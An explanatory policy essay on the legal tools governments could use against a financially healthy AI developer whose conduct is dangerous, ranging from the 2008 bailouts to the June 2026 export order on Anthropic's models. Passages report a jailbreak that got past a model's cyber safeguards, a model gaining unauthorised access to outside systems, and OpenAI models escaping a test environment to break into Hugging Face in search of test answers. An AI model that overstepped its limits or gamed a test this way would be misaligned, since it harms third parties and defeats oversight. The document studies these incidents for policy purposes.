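# Intervening in a solvent AI developer whose conduct is dangerous

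## Why the rescue tools of 2008 depend on a failing firm

Intervention in a solvent AI developer is government action against a company that pays its bills but whose conduct endangers people outside it. The companies concerned are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known modern precedent for sudden state intervention in large private companies is the financial crisis of 2008, when the United States government lent to, bought stakes in and in some cases took control of financial firms within a few weeks.

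In 2008, large firms were running out of money, and their collapse would have hurt others. The same shortage gave the government leverage, because it made the firms' boards willing to accept harsh terms in exchange for a rescue. An AI developer's conduct may be dangerous while its finances are healthy. An offer of money with conditions attached then provides no leverage, because the company does not need the money.

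### Solvency and profit

A firm is solvent if it can pay its debts as they fall due and owns more than it owes. A firm can meet one condition but not the other. For example, a company with valuable buildings but no cash may own far more than it owes and still miss this week's payroll. This condition is called illiquidity, and it matters a good deal for what happened in 2008.

Solvency does not require profit, which is revenue in excess of costs over some period. A firm can lose money every quarter for ten years and remain solvent if investors keep buying its shares or lending to it. A profitable firm can also fail if a large debt falls due when nobody will refinance it. The government's leverage over a developer therefore depends on whether anyone else will give the developer money.

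### How the 2008 tools worked

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to lend to non-bank companies in unusual and exigent circumstances. In 2008, the law required the Fed to first obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banking institutions. Because the firm needed cash, sometimes within days, and no private lender would provide it, the Fed could ask for collateral and an interest rate that a firm with other lenders would have refused. In 2010 Congress limited the power to programmes open to many borrowers, so the Fed could not now repeat its most famous loan in the same form.

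On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve (2008) authorised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to lend up to $85 billion for 24 months to American International Group (AIG), an insurer close to bankruptcy. AIG would pay interest at 8.5 percentage points above three-month Libor, then a standard benchmark for lending between banks, and it pledged all its assets as collateral. The government also received 79.9% of the company's equity and a veto over dividends, and it expected AIG to repay the loan by selling parts of its business. The New York Fed's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008) listed the equity stake among the features meant to protect and compensate taxpayers. These terms secured repayment and compensated the government for its risk, but the announcement did not address which risks AIG could take in future.

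AIG did not consider itself insolvent. Insurance Journal's *AIG Statement on $85 Billion Federal Reserve Loan* (2008) gives the board's description of a solid company with over $1 trillion in assets and substantial equity but serious liquidity problems, and calls the loan the best alternative available. Giving up four fifths of the company was a reasonable trade, since the other alternative was bankruptcy, in which shareholders usually get little or nothing. In November the Federal Reserve (2008) announced easier terms. The Treasury would put in $40 billion of capital, which would cut the credit line to $60 billion, and the interest margin would fall to 3 percentage points.

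One of AIG's largest shareholders, Starr International, sued over the equity stake and sought more than $20 billion. The trial court agreed that the government had broken section 13(3) by taking the shares, according to the appeal ruling, *Starr International Company v. US* (2017), but it awarded the shareholders no compensation. The Federal Reserve (2015) continued to defend the rescue as legal and its terms as "appropriately tough". The appeal judges then held that the shareholders lacked standing, the right to bring such a claim, according to Justia's summary, *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). That left the question of the Fed's power unsettled. An official who wanted four fifths of a healthy company could not rely on this precedent, because the AIG stake depended on the consent of a desperate board and the trial court thought even that consent was not enough.

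The Capital Purchase Program, part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program that Congress created in October 2008, reached far more firms on gentler terms. Banks needed capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, when private investors were reluctant to supply it. The Treasury offered to buy preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and rank ahead of common stock. The law firm Willkie (2008) told its clients that the Treasury would invest up to $25 billion or 3% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, for a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. According to another firm, Jones Walker (2008), for three years a bank also needed the Treasury's consent to raise its common dividend or buy back shares. The bank also had to hand over warrants, which are rights to buy common stock at a set price, worth 15% of the investment. The Treasury restricted executive pay as well, according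 to Lawson and Kulam's *US Capital Purchase Program*. The Treasury began by soliciting nine of the largest banks, which held 55% of all banking assets, to draw in the rest.

This programme counts against the claim that rescue tools need a failing firm. The US Treasury (2009) said it was meant to strengthen "healthy, viable" institutions, and participation was voluntary. ProPublica's *Capital Purchase Program* qualifies both points, reporting that some participants turned out to be not so healthy and that a number of bank chiefs said regulators had strongly urged them to join. Those regulators already supervised the banks and would go on doing so, a relationship that frontier developers have never had with any regulator. The Treasury's hold also weakened once private investors came back. As Jones Walker explained, a bank could redeem the Treasury's shares within the first three years if it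 raised the money through a new share offering and its regulator agreed.

AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also exceptions. AIG's trouble was more a shortage of cash than a proven excess of debts over assets. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator put them into conservatorship in September 2008 under a statute that allowed this on several grounds besides insolvency. The premise still holds if "failing" covers any firm that is short of cash or capital and cannot get it elsewhere. Where the government could act without such a shortage, it used legal powers that Congress had already given it over a regulated industry.

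### Which developers need money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could refuse a 2008-style offer today. Its initial public offering totaled a record $81 billion, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each, nearly all by the company itself (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day on the Nasdaq, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

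The amount Anthropic raised is close to AIG's 2008 credit line, before adjusting for inflation. AIG gave up 79.9% of its equity for that line and still had to repay whatever it drew, with interest. Anthropic gave its new investors about a twentieth of the company for money it never has to repay.

A government that bought Anthropic shares on the open market would get a financial interest but hardly any say in how the company trains its models. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

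Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Without stock-based pay and some non-cash charitable charges, the company made a margin of 15%. The headline losses are much larger, at $104 billion over nine months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that is an accounting charge, which arises mainly because Anthropic had issued convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, and the notes rose in value along with the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the company profitable outright, though it made a loss under standard accounting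 rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

Anthropic's solvency is less open to argument. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $6.2 billion of debt. The weak point is its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, with $70 billion due within a year. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 70% by value of its main computing contracts, which total $630 billion, are non-cancellable.

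OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, depends on its investors far more. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In the third quarter it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the loss at $10.9 billion, the figure the company reported to investors. OpenAI has been trying to close a scaled-back funding round of $20 billion and has given investors more time to decide. It is unprofitable, and will stay solvent only as long as others are willing to fund its losses.

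Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no such gap. It earned $40.58 billion in operating income in the same quarter (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026) and can pay for AI research out of advertising and cloud computing. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, has just posted its first operating profit as a public company, with $7.6 billion of revenue from AI (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). SpaceX's AI division has still lost more money than it has made, Ortutay notes, so for now the parent company's resources matter more than the division's results.

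Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly if it cannot raise more soon, and a fall in AI shares would hurt OpenAI sooner still. In a crash, a developer with computing contracts it cannot cancel might ask for a federal rescue, much as AIG did, and the government could then attach safety conditions. But the timing would depend on investors, who might lose faith in a careful developer while continuing to fund a reckless one. A developer short of cash also has more reason to skip expensive safety work, so its conduct could be at its worst while the government waits for the money to run out.

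### Dangerous conduct and the targets of an order

Dangerous conduct means running the company in a way that creates a serious risk of harm to outsiders, whether or not the harm has happened yet. One example is training a model that can write and run its own code, on machines with an open internet connection, without a tested way of cutting the model off. Another is when the company's own testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks and advise against release, but the executives keep to the launch date.

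The last example is hiding incidents. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A developer that hid such an event from the owners of those systems and from the authorities would leave others exposed to a danger that only it knew about. None of these examples involves a missed payment, and a company could do all of them while financially healthy.

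A government can aim a measure at a model, a practice, a person or the whole firm. An order to withdraw one model leaves the company free to build the next one in the same way. An order against a practice, such as training with live internet access, covers every model the company trains. Removing an executive who concealed an incident helps when the problem is that person's judgement or honesty, but helps less if the successor faces the same pressures. Measures against the whole firm, such as halting its operations or replacing its board, affect everything it does, including harmless products that customers rely on. The AIG loan applied to the whole firm because the firm was the borrower. Most dangerous conduct at an AI developer will probably call for a narrower measure.

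A government that cannot buy a developer's consent has to issue an order, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026, and a law must authorize that order. Bank supervision and nuclear regulation offer four models. A cease-and-desist order lets a regulator make a bank stop an unsafe practice while the bank is still sound. Prompt corrective action requires regulators to impose set measures when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Removal orders let regulators take an executive out of a firm, and conservatorship lets them run the firm in place of its board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue an immediately effective order, which binds a nuclear operator before any hearing takes place.

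## What officials can do under existing law

Officials who want to stop dangerous conduct at a solvent AI developer have to start with existing laws, and Congress wrote the main US ones for other purposes. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) finds no clear, public process for restricting access to a privately developed model. Federal officials have still done so once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two newest models for almost three weeks.

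### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

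Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

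A letter from Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time that day, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a named item now needs an export licence. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", Lutnick wrote, as quoted from Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could apply through the department's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes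 Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Cyber Security News.

The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter, whereas Herrera and Nolan place a 90-minute ultimatum earlier that Friday, before the letter came. Either way, Anthropic had no time to sort its users by nationality and no reliable way to check it, so it switched both models off for everybody. They were offline by 10 pm, while its other models stayed available.

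Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, while keeping the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

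The withdrawal had conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic offered more in its own announcement, including giving government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and providing computing power for joint research.

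### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, set out the government's case on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer product from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

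Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Officials had provided only verbal evidence by the evening of the order. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists publicly objected to the ban.

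The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic's tests concern what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Sacks was also worried about what someone with a better jailbreak might get, since only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from accessing the abilities of Mythos. That worry is reasonable, because Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and expects someone eventually to find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

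But the same was true on 9 June, and CEPA, a policy institute, notes that both the US and UK governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. It was also true of other developers' models, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). On the public evidence, Amazon's finding justified a quick repair but probably not a worldwide withdrawal of the product.

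Officials may also have acted out of concern about Chinese access. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos and might copy it by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Export controls suit this kind of concern far better than a jailbreak.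 However, Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, so the company had no chance to respond.

### How export control law reached a running model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which is private and binds one company immediately. BIS has mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

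The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Export rules could therefore apply to sharing technology with an engineer who works in San Francisco. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other permits a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality, not just those from the listed countries. According to Harvard Law Review's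 *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

How far the export control power extends depends on what the government is controlling. Rozenshtein thinks the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the easiest case because they are plainly technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees. The government could arguably control dangerous outputs, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. The June order covered any use of the models. But Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill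 to give BIS power over remote access.

The government's best answer is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology inside it if a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model by sending it enough questions, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay argues in response that the rules do not treat giving a foreign person object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. No court has settled the point. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

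BIS has since written a rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it presents as a measure about advanced chips and servers. The rule restricts shipments to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have put model weights on the control list but that the government never enforced. Neither change gives a second order like the June one a stronger legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route under the existing rules, in which BIS would identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish them in a temporary control category that applies to every developer.

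### What an export order misses

Export law governs who receives a model and has little to do with how a company builds one or what its American staff do with it. After 12 June, Anthropic's US employees could lawfully have kept running Mythos 5 inside the company and begun training a more capable successor. The order did not affect the company's management or its procedures for deciding when a model is safe to release.

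A few weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had without being told to escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Spencer Fane explains that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Because the danger arose during OpenAI's own testing, a licence requirement for foreign users would not have addressed it, though it might have removed some foreign employees from the team running the test.

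Even for products on sale, the June order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. The company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality (HSF Kramer, 2026). A developer that could verify this information might obey an identical order and keep serving every American customer, including any who wanted to attack a power company.

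### How well the order worked

The order led to a shutdown less than five hours after the letter and less than two days after Jassy's call. A procedure with notice and a hearing could not have been that fast, and the speed would have been very valuable if Fable 5 really had been giving attackers new abilities.

The public evidence for the decision was thin. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers held a view close to the company's.

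The order covered only two models, which is narrower than shutting down a company. It still cut off a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including security teams using it for defence. It also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed for the repair. The eventual repair was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. An order to install such a classifier by a fixed date would have fitted the problem much better, but export law doesn't authorize one. Commerce could only withhold permission until Anthropic came up with something acceptable.

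Kessler confirmed that the decision went through no interagency review, because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. Members of Congress wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask about the decision, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls a significant new application of these powers. In August five senators asked which standards the administration applies and how a company can challenge a restriction. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

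The order succeeded in extracting commitments from Anthropic. Unlike AIG in 2008, Anthropic had plenty of investors, but it was preparing to list its shares and needed the government's permission to sell its best products. The jailbreak concerned one product, while the conditions for lifting the order extend to Anthropic's future models. The conditions are also vague, and Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no procedural guarantees.

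Other developers noticed. OpenAI had received no known letter of this kind, but in late June, at the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved partners. At the House hearing, Kessler said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer does not cooperate with the government before release, S&P Global reported.

### Defence production and emergency economic powers

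The Defense Production Act of 1950 was designed to make companies produce things. Title I lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, if the national defence needs them. An official could use this to get testing services or computing time from a developer. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and an aggressive reading of this power might include directing computing power away from a reckless company. The Act makes that difficult, because the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

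The Act's power to demand information is more useful. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an official would first have to check that they are still in force.

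The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once the president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The Treasury already uses the Act to forbid certain cloud-based services to Russia, so the Act's application to remote services is better established than export control law's.

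But the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a careless training run in California does not. The Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which the Harvard essay describes as a serious obstacle because a model's answers arguably fall into that category. A related 2019 executive order on communications technology is also a poor fit because it was meant to keep dangerous foreign products out of the country. Emergency powers could probably help to cut off a hostile foreign customer or investor, but they offer little against a US developer whose own practices are the problem.

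### Consumer protection and state law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely tells customers it has tested a model for dangerous abilities is deceiving them in the ordinary sense. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. After an administrative hearing, the FTC can order a company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction, which is usually quicker. Its orders can cover models as well as advertisements. In 2021 a settlement with the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

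This power fits best when customers are the ones at risk, and less well when a developer is honest with its customers but endangers other people, for instance by training a model that might break into other companies' networks.

State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and can ask a court for injunctions and civil penalties. They sometimes have other leverage. In 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to restructure without opposition from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In return, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained conditions, including that a safety committee of the nonprofit have authority to halt a model's release. No federal agency has express authority to do that. Jennings could obtain these conditions because OpenAI needed something from the government, much as AIG had. Attorneys general lack this leverage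 over Anthropic and Google, which were never nonprofits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. These provisions give officials information about training and internal use, which the June order did not cover.

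SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a model or a practice. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. A draft bill in Congress would override state safety laws for frontier AI, including the RAISE Act and SB 53, for three years.

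### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Unlike US law, EU law includes an express power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, a noticeable expense but one the company could easily afford.

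The Act also gives the Commission ways to gather evidence first. Its AI Office can demand documents and can require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a suspected systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it while the product stays on sale. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments, it can make them binding by a formal decision. This process makes each side's position much clearer than the private exchange of letters in June did.

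The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have had trouble using it to stop the test in which OpenAI's unreleased model escaped. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so an American developer could comply in full and carry on everywhere else.

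### The June executive order and the September accord

The US administration's declared policy relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before launch, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary, given what happened to Anthropic.

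Agencies had until 1 August to set up the review framework. According to Spencer Fane, that date passed without a publicly confirmed framework. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish one, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), so a developer that wanted to cooperate could not look up which of its models the review covered.

On 29 September, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive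 order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to set minimum internal standards for the controls,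 and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These are sensible requests, and they cover training and internal testing, which the export order could not regulate. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan notes, and no penalty for a company that hires no auditor or ignores what its auditor finds. If a company publicly claimed to have kept its promises when it had not, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive. If it openly broke them, Commerce could send another "is informed" letter, which would limit who may use the company's models but would not require the company to add the missing controls.

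## Establishing that conduct is dangerous enough to act on

Before giving an order, an official needs a legal standard that separates dangerous conduct from ordinary risk-taking, and evidence that a particular company has failed to meet it. Bank and nuclear regulators have applied general standards of this kind for decades. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, however, came without a published standard and with little public evidence. According to Spencer Fane, the senators who wrote to the administration in August also asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk.

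### Unsafe or unsound practices at banks

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, lets US bank regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" at a solvent bank. To open a case, the agency needs only an opinion that the bank is engaging or has engaged in such a practice, or reasonable cause to believe that it is about to. The agency must then state the facts in a notice to the bank and, unless the bank consents, establish them at a hearing. To issue a temporary order, which takes effect immediately, it must also determine that the practice is likely to harm the bank or its depositors before the case ends.

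The Act does not define "unsafe or unsound practice". The classic definition comes from a 1966 memorandum to Congress by John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then regulated savings and loan associations. It covers any act or omission that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and that could, if it continued, cause "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the deposit insurance funds. The harm only has to be possible, which gives regulators wide discretion. But the definition does not mention harm to customers or anyone else outside the institution.

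*Gulf Federal v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981) concerned a Louisiana savings association that had calculated interest on some loans in a way its contracts did not allow. The Board ordered it to stop and repay the borrowers, arguing that the public might otherwise lose confidence in the association. A federal appeals court accepted Horne's definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" as authoritative but rejected the Board's argument, which it thought would lead to "open-ended supervision". It limited the phrase to practices with a reasonably direct effect on an association's financial soundness. Gulf Federal may well have cheated its borrowers, but the overcharging did not threaten its own finances.

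In October 2025 two bank regulators, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), proposed a regulation that would define "unsafe or unsound practice" more narrowly. They received 36 comments and adopted the definition almost unchanged. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 2 November 2026. A practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it is imprudent in Horne's sense and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely, if continued, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Financial condition means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*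 (2026).

The biggest change is from "possible" harm to "likely" harm. The agencies refused to attach a percentage to "likely" but said the probability must be more than speculative. Opponents replied that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent, and that the rule would stop regulators from dealing with improbable disasters. The agencies pointed to a milder tool, the "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that the bank must address. To issue one, examiners need only show that material harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions. The agencies think they could have issued one to Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, a year before it failed, because a sharp rise in interest rates was foreseeable. However, under the same rule, failing to fix such a matter is not in itself an unsafe practice.

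Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since asked regulators to scrap the higher bar, warning that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

### Adequate protection in nuclear regulation

Nuclear law covers risks to people outside the company. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a reactor only if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define this phrase, so the Commission works out what it requires through detailed technical rules and case-by-case judgments. It generally presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it follows the rules.

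Adequate protection takes priority over the operator's finances, though it does not mean zero risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider them only when it demands safety beyond that level.

The burden of proof also differs. A reactor operator has to persuade the regulator that the plant is safe before running it, whereas a bank regulator has to prove that something is wrong at a bank that is already open. If AI developers had the reactor operator's burden, they would have to show that their training and testing were safe enough, and officials would not need to prove that a model was dangerous.

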